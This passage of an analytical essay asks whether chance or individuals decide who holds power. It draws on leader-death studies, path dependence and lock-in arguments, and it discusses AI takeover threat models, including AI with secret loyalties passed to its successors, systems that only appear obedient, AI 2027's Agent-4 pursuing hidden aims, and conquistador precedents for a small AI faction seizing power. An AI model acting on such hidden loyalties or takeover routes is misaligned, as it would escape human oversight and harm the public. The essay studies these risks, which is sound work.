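T is the number of years on each side, and σ² is the ordinary variance of annual growth. θ is how much growth changes when a leader is one standard deviation better, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If leaders have no effect, θ is zero and J is 1.

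| Leaders who died | Number | J | Effect of one standard deviation in leader quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 1.5 percentage points of growth a year |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2.1 percentage points a year |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | none detected |

An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year makes an economy about a third larger after twenty years. The result for all leaders is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, one of the two main tests would give a result this extreme about 6% of the time, and the other about 2%. When the economists repeated the analysis with the dates moved back five or six years, they found nothing unusual.

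Growth changed more than usual after a leader's death, but in both directions, and on average it neither rose nor fell. This is what one would expect if some successors were better and others worse. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards.

The effect was concentrated among autocrats, particularly those without political parties or a legislature to contest their rule. The study detected no effect for autocrats in countries with parties. It also detected none in the poorest countries, perhaps because leaders of weak states had few means to act. Inflation changed after autocrats died, but the study found no convincing evidence of changes in trade policy or armed conflict. Wars are rare, however, so 57 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect on them.

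We can learn little about any particular leader from these results. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much individual leaders contributed to growth, and found few whose effects were statistically significant. Leaders can therefore matter even when it is very hard to tell which ones did, which is a good reason to distrust confident accounts of what one executive or president changed.

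Growth is also only indirectly related to who holds power. The same two economists studied a more closely related question in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), which examines assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They reasoned that once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely determines whether the leader dies. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Of about 250 serious attempts, 59 killed the leader, and the economists compared these with the failures.

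Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt on an autocrat failed. No comparable effect on institutions was found when the target was a democratic leader. Evidence also suggested that successful assassinations intensified small conflicts.

This is probably the best historical evidence that an accident can affect whether power stays concentrated, as well as who holds it. It does not show that accidents usually do, since a difference of 13 points means that in most countries the outcome did not depend on whether the bullet hit. Part of the difference could also come from autocrats becoming more repressive after surviving an attempt.

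### Where someone could stop an AI-enabled coup

If individuals matter less when leaders are constrained, AI could make them matter more by removing the constraints. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen with AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

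The report describes three main dangers. AI systems that replace staff might obey only one leader. They might have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public while waiting to serve one person. And a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Someone could use AI to stage a coup in several ways. A head of state could get the armed forces to buy robots that obey him even when his orders are illegal. He could also fill the civil service with loyal AI and use it to surveil, censor and pursue his opponents until none were left. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later generations until one of them controlled military equipment. Someone with exclusive access to AI could also use it to design new weapons or hack robots that the army already owned.

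Several steps on these routes still depend on a person.

| Route | Who could stop it | Who could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Military robots that obey the head of state | A procurement official who insists that the law comes before the leader's orders | The head of state, by giving the illegal order |
| Loyal AI throughout the government | A judge who blocks the deployment | The president, by replacing staff who object |
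| Secret loyalties | An engineer or outside auditor who finds the loyalty and reveals it | The chief executive, by ordering AI systems to insert it |
| New weapons or hacked robots | A colleague who notices the work and reports it, or who refuses to give one person sole access | Whoever has that access, by starting the attack |

Protest may not be enough to prevent a concentration of power. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits and managers overrule them. In another, officials resign and the press objects, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it. Only people whose consent he legally or practically needs could stop him.

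A leader can replace an engineer who refuses an order with one who may agree, but an engineer who reveals a secret plan may ruin it even if everyone else stays silent. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is over 99% if a hundred people know, 40% if ten know, and 5% if only one knows.

These numbers are only an illustration, since real colleagues influence one another and a plotter would choose people he trusted. But they show how automation changes the role of chance. Among a hundred people, someone will almost certainly talk, whoever they are, but with only ten, the plot's success could easily depend on who they happen to be. Once AI has replaced all of them, the only human decision left is the leader's.

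Someone planning a coup needs soldiers to obey, and each unit that receives an illegal order may refuse it. Ordinary coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, but those battalions still had to obey. A thousand copies of one AI model would probably all respond in the same way, so their makers would in effect decide whether they obey, perhaps years before the order is given. Strikes would also have less effect if machines could do the strikers' work.

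Individual choices could still matter if AI takes over work that soldiers do now. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to seize power. A model that reliably refused would have the same effect as many soldiers disobeying orders. But its refusal would depend on the few people who wrote and tested its rules, and on whether a later leader could have those rules changed.

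A successful plotter might not keep power either. Forethought notes that someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only seemed obedient. The systems might then take power for themselves.

### OpenAI's five days without its chief executive

A dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how much staff can matter while a company still needs them. On 17 November, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive and said that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the board's six members made the decision, and the other two were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman.

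More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed and publicly expressed regret for his part in the removal. By 22 November Altman was set to return as chief executive, and most of the four directors were leaving the board.

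In Capoccia and Kelemen's terms, Altman's removal and return at OpenAI looks like a critical juncture that ended close to where it began. The removal probably depended on Sutskever. If he had sided with Altman at the start, there would have been only three votes out of six for removal, one short of a majority. His later change of mind mattered less, because by then almost the whole company was threatening to leave.

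People who emphasise structural causes can explain Altman's return with little reference to his character. Microsoft had invested billions, and many employees expected to sell valuable shares soon. The board had legal authority but could not keep the staff or satisfy the investors, so its position was weak whoever sat on it.

That explanation holds only as long as a company needs its staff. If AI systems had done OpenAI's research, a threat by 700 people to resign would have had little effect, which would have helped the board against the chief executive. Obedient AI favours whoever controls the systems during a dispute, and it may not be clear in advance who that will be.

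The episode also shows how hard it is to tell which outcomes a critical juncture affected. It clearly mattered for control of OpenAI, but its effect on who will eventually hold power through AI is much less certain, because several other companies were building similar systems and continued their work that week.

### One vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives a single decision far greater consequences. OpenBrain, a leading American company, uses an AI system called Agent-4 to do most of its research. The company's safety researchers find evidence that the system has aims of its own, and a whistleblower leaks their findings to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials must then decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese project is only months behind.

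The scenario has two endings. If the committee continues, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and AI systems later take control and kill almost everyone. If the committee slows down, researchers restrict Agent-4, investigate it, and eventually replace it with systems whose reasoning they can follow. Humans survive and become very rich, but the committee's members have enormous power over what happens next.

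The whistleblower's choice matters as well as the vote, because without it the public would not have known there was anything to decide. The two endings are vastly different for most people, but power becomes highly concentrated in both. The vote determines whether AI systems or a small group of humans hold that power, and has much less effect on whether it becomes concentrated at all.

The fork isn't evidence that a real vote would matter so much, since its authors wrote both endings, but it does make their assumptions easy to examine. They assume that competition has already made slowing down dangerous and tempting for the company to reject, but has not quite settled the decision. A writer who thought that competition would lead almost any committee to continue, or that the problem with Agent-4 would be easy to fix, would give the vote less importance.

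### Would someone similar have taken their place?

Structures also help select the individuals. Someone unwilling to build very capable AI is unlikely to end up running a company that is racing to build it, and if they did, investors might replace them. According to this objection, it matters little who holds the job, because the next candidate would have acted in much the same way. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge that many large historical studies explain the different paths countries take at critical junctures by earlier conditions, not by decisions made at the time.

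In the study of leaders' deaths, the formula for J includes ρ, the correlation between successive leaders. If every successor were a copy of the person who died, ρ would be 1, and J would also be 1, however much power leaders had. Jones and Olken could therefore get their result only if leaders affected growth and successors differed enough to change it. They found both among autocrats, so the process that selected these rulers did not supply close substitutes.

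The result for democracies is harder to interpret. Elections may have produced similar leaders, or parliaments and courts may have prevented different leaders from acting differently, and the data fit both explanations. The difference matters for AI because replacing staff with obedient systems would remove some of the restraints on leaders but might not change how a country or company chooses them.

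Selection can also favour some traits and leave others to chance. A race between AI companies may favour executives who are ambitious and willing to take risks, but their success is little evidence of whether they would refuse an illegal order from a president, or give one themselves. If few of the people who could reach such a position would seize power when given the chance, the accident of who holds it may decide whether anyone does, but if nearly all of them would, it decides only who rules.

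The answer also depends on how long the opportunity lasts. Suppose one in ten of the people who could plausibly hold an office would try to use AI to seize power. If the opportunity lasts for only one holder's term, there is a 10% chance that somebody tries, and whether it happens depends on who holds the office. If it lasts for ten holders, chosen independently, the chance rises to 65%. Over a long enough period, the structure of the office matters more than the character of any one holder, because someone willing will eventually hold it.

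## The view that the outcome is open now and will later be fixed

People who hold an office eventually leave it, and each new holder might misuse it. Some writers expect advanced AI to end this kind of succession. Whoever held power at that point, perhaps by accident, could keep it or pass it to successors with the same aims for as long as civilisation lasts.

These writers can accept much of the other two views about competition and individuals, but they add that timing matters. Who happens to rule makes only a temporary difference as long as every regime eventually falls, but it could make a permanent difference if regimes stopped falling soon afterward.

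### Why early accidents can count for more

The economist Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes built a machine whose typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were soon selling typewriters that had no typebars to jam and a more sensible arrangement of keys, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

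David traces this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. Firms wanted machines that typists already knew how to use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most firms had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adopted Remington's layout.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. It shows that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo the result. Scholars still dispute whether the QWERTY keyboard is worse than its rivals, but a technology does not have to be inferior for its adoption to be path dependent.

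David compares the spread of QWERTY to drawing balls from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. At the start, the expected final share of red is one half. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected final share of red rises to two thirds. (The expected final share always equals the current share, because each colour's chance of gaining a ball is the same as its share.)

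If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red ball leaves 51 red balls out of 101, which raises the expected final share of red from 50% to about 50.5%. The draw is as random as before, but it matters far less because so many balls are already there. In the urn that starts with two balls, the first draw accounts for a third of the variance in the final share, and the first ten draws account for five sixths. Once that urn holds 100 balls, all later draws together account for only 2%.

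In this simple version, every final share of red is equally likely at the start, from almost none to almost all, so neither colour has to win. Early luck decides how evenly the balls are divided. David's account of keyboards uses a generalised urn with unbounded increasing returns, in which one colour's share is certain to approach 100% and luck decides only which colour that is. His later paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), emphasises that path-dependent processes can differ in this way, both in how predictable they are and in whether they lock in.

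Path dependence alone would therefore not prove that early luck decides whether power becomes concentrated. The urn also leaves out deliberate effort. People who gain an early advantage usually try to protect it, and the argument about AI is mainly about how well they could succeed.

### What counts as lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

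Finnveden and colleagues count a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen sharply, even if someone could still change it. Their definition is meant to include a dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but never will. Other writers define lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change, which excludes this case.

The definition also covers outcomes that involve no dictator, such as human extinction. Another example is a future in which many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, so that nobody can ever coordinate them again. That would lock in a wide dispersal of power.

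Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Suppose that each century brings a 1% chance that power becomes permanently concentrated and a 3% chance that it becomes permanently dispersed. The probability that it ends up concentrated is then one in four. If both chances were ten times smaller, the wait would be about ten times longer, but the probability would still be one in four. An event changes this probability only if it changes the ratio of the two chances.

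### How rulers could make their power last

The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It could build an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution and put it in charge of robot police and soldiers, who would stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally start up an original one to check that the systems in charge still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle arguments about the American constitution.

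A stored AGI could answer questions about new cases, which written documents can't do. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology invented since their deaths, for example. The stored AGI would also be very hard to damage. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption. If an institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it gets the digit wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%. The institution would have to keep the copies far apart, because copies in the same building could all burn together.

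Death has limited every ruler so far, and MacAskill thinks technology could remove that limit too. Medicine might stop people from ageing, or a ruler might train an AI to imitate him closely. With such an AI in the 1950s, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and a dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. People might even alter their own minds, for example by making themselves unable to doubt their religion or party.

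Fewer things might also disturb a ruler's plans. New inventions have often upset established powers, but they would stop at technological maturity, the point at which society has discovered essentially everything it can. A global hegemon (a state or alliance that dominated the whole world) would have no foreign rivals to force it to change.

Even without a hegemon, power could stop changing hands if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill's example is the settlement of space. If nobody can conquer a defended star system, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely, apart from trade and gifts. A rule of finders keepers would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Small events shortly before settlement could then have very long-lasting effects. But the advantage of defence could preserve a division among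 thousands of groups just as well as a monopoly.

Several of these changes could come close together. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, while people would still need time to think. They illustrate this by imagining twentieth-century history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only a day to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. A shorter crisis gives people less time to correct mistakes, and may make the outcome depend more on who happens to be making the decisions.

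### A third of the variance this century

MacAskill estimates that events this century will resolve about a third of today's uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as the expected variance in its value. He attributes most of that third, and so more than a sixth of the total, to things other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

The first draw from the two-ball urn also resolves a third of the variance. A third is a very large share for one century, since each would account for only 0.01% if civilisation lasted a million years and every century mattered equally. But even on MacAskill's estimate, two thirds of the variance would remain, so later events together would decide more than this century's.

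The number is his personal judgement, not derived from data, and depends partly on how soon he expects AI to transform research. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the same argument, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. People who think this less likely should expect less of the variance to disappear by 2100.

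His estimate also concerns how good the future will be, not who controls it. Two rival rulers might produce equally good futures, and then the chance events that decided which of them won would explain none of this variance. One ruler could also produce very different futures depending on whether he later chose to share power.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could last indefinitely even if it lacked the means to do so when it began. MacAskill calls this process achieving "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government that can very probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time it finds ways to secure the next 20 years, which it then uses to secure another 40. After ten such periods, it would have ruled for 10,230 years.

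Whether a regime lasts permanently depends on how quickly the danger to it shrinks. If it has a 10% chance of falling in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and is certain to fall eventually. If the danger starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

| Risk in successive periods | Chance of surviving ten periods | Chance of never falling |
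|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and so on | 35% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk in each period is 10% divided by the period's number. The risk shrinks so slowly that the total across all periods is unlimited, so the regime is still certain to fall, although this could take an extremely long time. When the risk halves each period, the total is only 20%, and the regime could survive permanently.

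The regime in the last row faces more than half of its total danger in its first period. An opponent therefore has the best chance of bringing it down early, and surviving the start by luck could help the regime more than any later precaution. Early accidents also matter most in the urn, but here the regime is deliberately reducing the effect of later ones.

Some risks may be impossible to halve indefinitely. If the risk of collapse could never go below 0.1% per period, a regime that reached this level would still fall eventually, after about a thousand more periods on average. With ten-year periods, that is about 10,000 years, far longer than any government has lasted.

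MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, because AGI may come soon enough to help a regime that starts entrenching itself now. He suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have reached it. Their constitution has helped keep liberal values alive for more than two centuries, and the United States might build institutions on those values if it developed superintelligence first. This seems a weak example, since it depends on an outcome that nobody knows yet. A fair test would also have to count the many constitutions that did not last.

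### The objection that effects wash out

People who doubt that present events can influence the far future often say that the effects of those events will fade. Suppose that in any century, concentrated power has a 20% chance of becoming dispersed, and dispersed power has the same chance of becoming concentrated. After one century, a world that started with concentrated power is 60 percentage points more likely to have concentrated power than a world that started with dispersed power. After ten centuries, the difference is only 0.6 points.

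Many of these doubters make an exception for human extinction, because it seems permanent. MacAskill replies that extinction may matter less than they think. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. He also gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life on Earth did. If both chances were exactly 50%, there would be a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. Preventing extinction would then usually change which civilisation exists in our part of the universe, and only sometimes whether there is one at all.

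MacAskill makes a similar point about AI takeover. AI systems that took control from humans would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who regrets this for its long-run effects has to judge that their civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason why someone could make that judgement but have no view on whether a world dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

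This argument is about consistency, so a sceptic could answer it by also giving up any opinion about the long-run effects of AI takeover. MacAskill needs his mechanisms to show that effects would last. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly but always settles in a slot. In the example above, if both 20% chances fell to zero after two centuries, the difference would stay at 36 percentage points from then on.

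Some past effects have lasted. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But destroying a movement for good is much easier than preserving one, and a regime trying to last for ever would have to do both.

### Why earlier regimes fell

Attempts to hold power permanently have a poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Finnveden and colleagues do not dispute this record, but they examine what brought regimes down and ask whether the same causes would still operate after AGI.

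Foreign enemies ended both of these regimes. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a world government would have no foreign enemies, but a regime that controls only one country could still be defeated from abroad unless defence had become much easier than attack. Internal revolt has brought down many other regimes, usually because soldiers or police joined it or let it happen. As in an AI-enabled coup, obedient machines could replace the people who might refuse orders, and they could also watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that renting computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall.

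New technologies have also undermined old values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These surprises would end at technological maturity. Finnveden and colleagues think they might stop mattering sooner, because a dominant government with unlimited loyal AI could adopt any useful invention before a weak opponent could exploit it.

The evidence on how much ageing matters to dictatorships is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the deaths of leaders were by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for some other reason first, so immortality would be most useful to a ruler who had already dealt with those other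 threats.

A regime would have to remove nearly all of these dangers to last. Suppose foreign enemies, revolt, new technology and succession each have a 1% chance per year of ending a regime. It would then last about 25 years on average. If it eliminated three of the four dangers, the average would rise to about 100 years, which is still far from permanent.

The historical record is hard to weigh. Every past regime relied on people who aged, disagreed and could change sides, so the failures of those regimes are weak evidence about one that did not rely on people. But nobody has run a state this way, and it might fail for reasons that never affected earlier states.

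### Whether AI can preserve its instructions

The argument also requires AI that keeps doing what its founders intended. Finnveden and colleagues accept that researchers do not yet know how to give advanced AI the goals they want. They argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough for its purposes. It could also use slow and expensive methods to check its systems, since it could ban faster competitors.

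That advantage comes only after the institution has become dominant. Before then, a company or country racing its rivals would have to build its systems under pressure, and might win with AI whose aims were slightly wrong. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people fail to solve this problem in time, misaligned AI is more likely to end up ruling the world than human politics is to continue as before, so failure would not necessarily keep the future open.

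Even an AI that starts with the right goals has to learn, and learning could change them. A perfect copy of the original goals would not prevent this, just as judges can read an unchanged law differently over time. If an AI's goals are mixed up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, new experiences might alter both.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to an earlier state and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss the decision or vote on it. A vote would remove random errors, but it would not help if every copy found the same new argument persuasive. The institution might then have to forbid certain kinds of philosophy, or even stop technological progress.

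Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years, partly because it could choose to stagnate. A society that stopped learning, however, might never develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. They also think a stable society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, unless aliens interfere, but they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every way in which an AI's values might drift. Even a few thousand years of stability would make an early accident in who gains power extremely important.

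### Rivals, second thoughts and early bargains

Several immortal rulers or institutions might survive together. A reader commenting on MacAskill's summary asked whether they would then be subject to natural selection, fighting until some had eliminated others. In that case the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. Strong defences could prevent such fights. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, so selection would have little effect. This seems less convincing if only some of the systems want to expand, because those would gradually hold a larger share of resources.

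People with the power to fix the future might also decline to use it. Finnveden and colleagues say that the future may not be very contingent from where we stand today. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar conclusions about what is good if they thought for long enough. In either case, it would matter less who happened to gain power first.

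MacAskill is less optimistic. Rulers have tried to entrench themselves throughout history, and a ruler who could live indefinitely would have more to gain from doing so. Even well-meaning leaders might think it reckless to leave a chance that fascists would one day take over. They could begin with modest measures, such as surveillance to prevent biological attacks during a period of rapid change, and later find that these measures had made them very hard to remove from power.

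If the outcome is still open, rivals also have a reason to bargain now. According to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Two countries with equal chances of dominating the world might each prefer a guaranteed half share to an all-or-nothing gamble. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to share, so they would need a way to hold the winner to the agreement. MacAskill thinks AGI could enforce such treaties if each side could verify what the other's systems were built to do. But the technology to verify this might not be ready until after one side had won.

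## Small groups that seized large states: luck or pattern

A small AI faction would start out far weaker than the rest of the world, so it would have to gain power before it could lock anything in. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later led the work on *AI 2027*, used three conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that starting out weak is less of an obstacle than it seems. He was responding to an argument that he named the China Argument in a later review of the post. According to that argument, China is far more capable than any one person yet can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human to do so.

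Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he based the first version of the post on Wikipedia articles. He said the cases prove nothing about AI, but he thought they were suggestive.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way inland, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months.

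The expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force about twice its size to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fought their way out one night in the summer of 1520, with heavy losses, and took shelter in the rival city of Tlaxcala. Cortés began his final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and the city fell in August.

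Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro said that he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca generals. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had set up as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a revolt. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

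In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and he got more support from home than the other two did. Some of his enemies had more cannon. By Kokotajlo's account, he had completed the plan by 1513.

### Why Kokotajlo ruled out luck

Any one great conqueror could have been lucky or exceptionally talented, but Kokotajlo thought it could not be a coincidence that three came from the same small region within a few decades, followed by dozens of less successful ones. He also denied picking three successes from a long list of failures. He wrote that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the Portuguese had no region comparable to the Indian Ocean where they could have failed.

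He attributed the successes to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, and thought the advantage in strategy and diplomacy came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent decades taking ports and building forts around Africa, while their opponents had never dealt with anyone like them.

He then tested some of this by publishing a list of predictions, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* (2020), and grading them after reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two American conquests. He concluded that horses had mattered most, followed by steel armour and steel weapons, and that handguns had mattered little. In Mexico a shipbuilder organised the building of a small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan, which may have been necessary for the Spanish victory.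 The Aztecs had excellent intelligence about Cortés from the start and learned quickly from their defeats, but they never quite mastered using pikes against cavalry. The Incas had heard nothing about Mexico, whereas Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out.

Pizarro's interview supports Kokotajlo's explanation but weakens his statistical argument. If Pizarro was copying Cortés, the two conquests are not independent tests of whether a small force can seize an empire. A defeat for Cortés in 1520 might have left Pizarro without a method to copy or the confidence that it would work, so an accident in Mexico could also have changed the history of Peru.

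The grading also has limits. Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and one reader pointed out that the criteria were vague. Another thought a book that old was a poor guide and recommended modern historians such as Matthew Restall, John Thornton and J. C. Sharman.

### Smallpox and civil war

The main objection to the post was that it gave disease too little weight. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* five years later, argued that smallpox and other Old World epidemics were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded, and that technology and strategy mattered much less.

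Kokotajlo replied that disease doesn't make such a victory much less surprising. If a small force faces a society 10,000 times its size and disease has already killed 90% of that society, the force must still defeat one 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this badly understated the effect of an epidemic, because a society that loses 90% of its people could lose far more than 90% of its ability to fight. Many of the survivors are sick, hungry or caring for relatives, and the chain of command may have collapsed.

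Kokotajlo added a caveat to the post limiting its conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but after reading three long histories he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct.

Kokotajlo has a reasonable case for Mexico. Cortés had captured the emperor and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the capital, and the disease killed his native allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the epidemic at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%. That range is wide, and at the lower end Cortés would probably have lost without smallpox, so its arrival in 1520 would have been among the luckiest accidents of the war.

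The withdrawal is harder to justify for Peru. Smallpox probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s, and two of his surviving sons then fought a civil war. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won it when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo accepts in his own grading that disease helped start this war. Afonso had no epidemic to help him, but he attacked ports, which are much smaller targets than empires.

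Kokotajlo's better defence of the caveated version was that civil wars, revolts and wars between neighbours are common. Someone looking for a divided state to attack usually won't have to wait long. Pizarro made two earlier voyages down the coast and turned back both times before he found the Incas divided. The timing of a crisis in any one empire may be an accident, but invaders who keep returning will probably find one eventually.

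### Whose conquest was it?

Spaniards made up about 1% of Cortés's army at the final assault on Tenochtitlan. One could describe the conquest as the overthrow of an unpopular empire by its subjects and neighbours, with a small group of foreigners ending up in charge.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall describes the search for native allies as a standard procedure of Spanish conquest throughout the Americas. Pedro de Alvarado entered highland Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of allies from central Mexico, and expected to exploit a rivalry between the two main Maya groups there. When Manco besieged Cuzco in 1536, he would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces without their Andean allies, whose numbers grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000 during the siege.

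Kokotajlo's later account of conquest, in the short June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, is compatible with this. He described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror does this partly by winning battles and partly by offering a better Schelling point than his rivals. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. The conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. On this account, we can't predict the outcome by comparing the two sides' initial strength, because most of the winner's eventual army starts out belonging to someone else.

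The reader who recommended Restall also told Kokotajlo that Cortés and Pizarro had overthrown fairly new and very unpopular empires. The reader added that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who were more fragmented and therefore more resilient. The Montejo family began its conquest of Yucatán in 1527 and took about twenty years to gain a secure foothold. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. No Maya ruler had as much authority as Atahualpa, so capturing one gained the Spaniards little. Power that is already concentrated may therefore be easier for a small group to seize.

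The conquerors did not keep what they seized. The Spanish crown removed Cortés as governor of Mexico within a few years. Supporters of a rival Spaniard murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the king of Portugal replaced Afonso in 1515. Kokotajlo was astonished that men so busy fighting one another could conquer anything, and he took it as a sign that competing AI systems might manage it too. But in each case the power ended up with a European monarchy, which was not a small group. If Cortés had died in the retreat from Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards in Cuba would probably have sent someone else, as they had in 1517, 1518 and 1520.

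### Counting the failures

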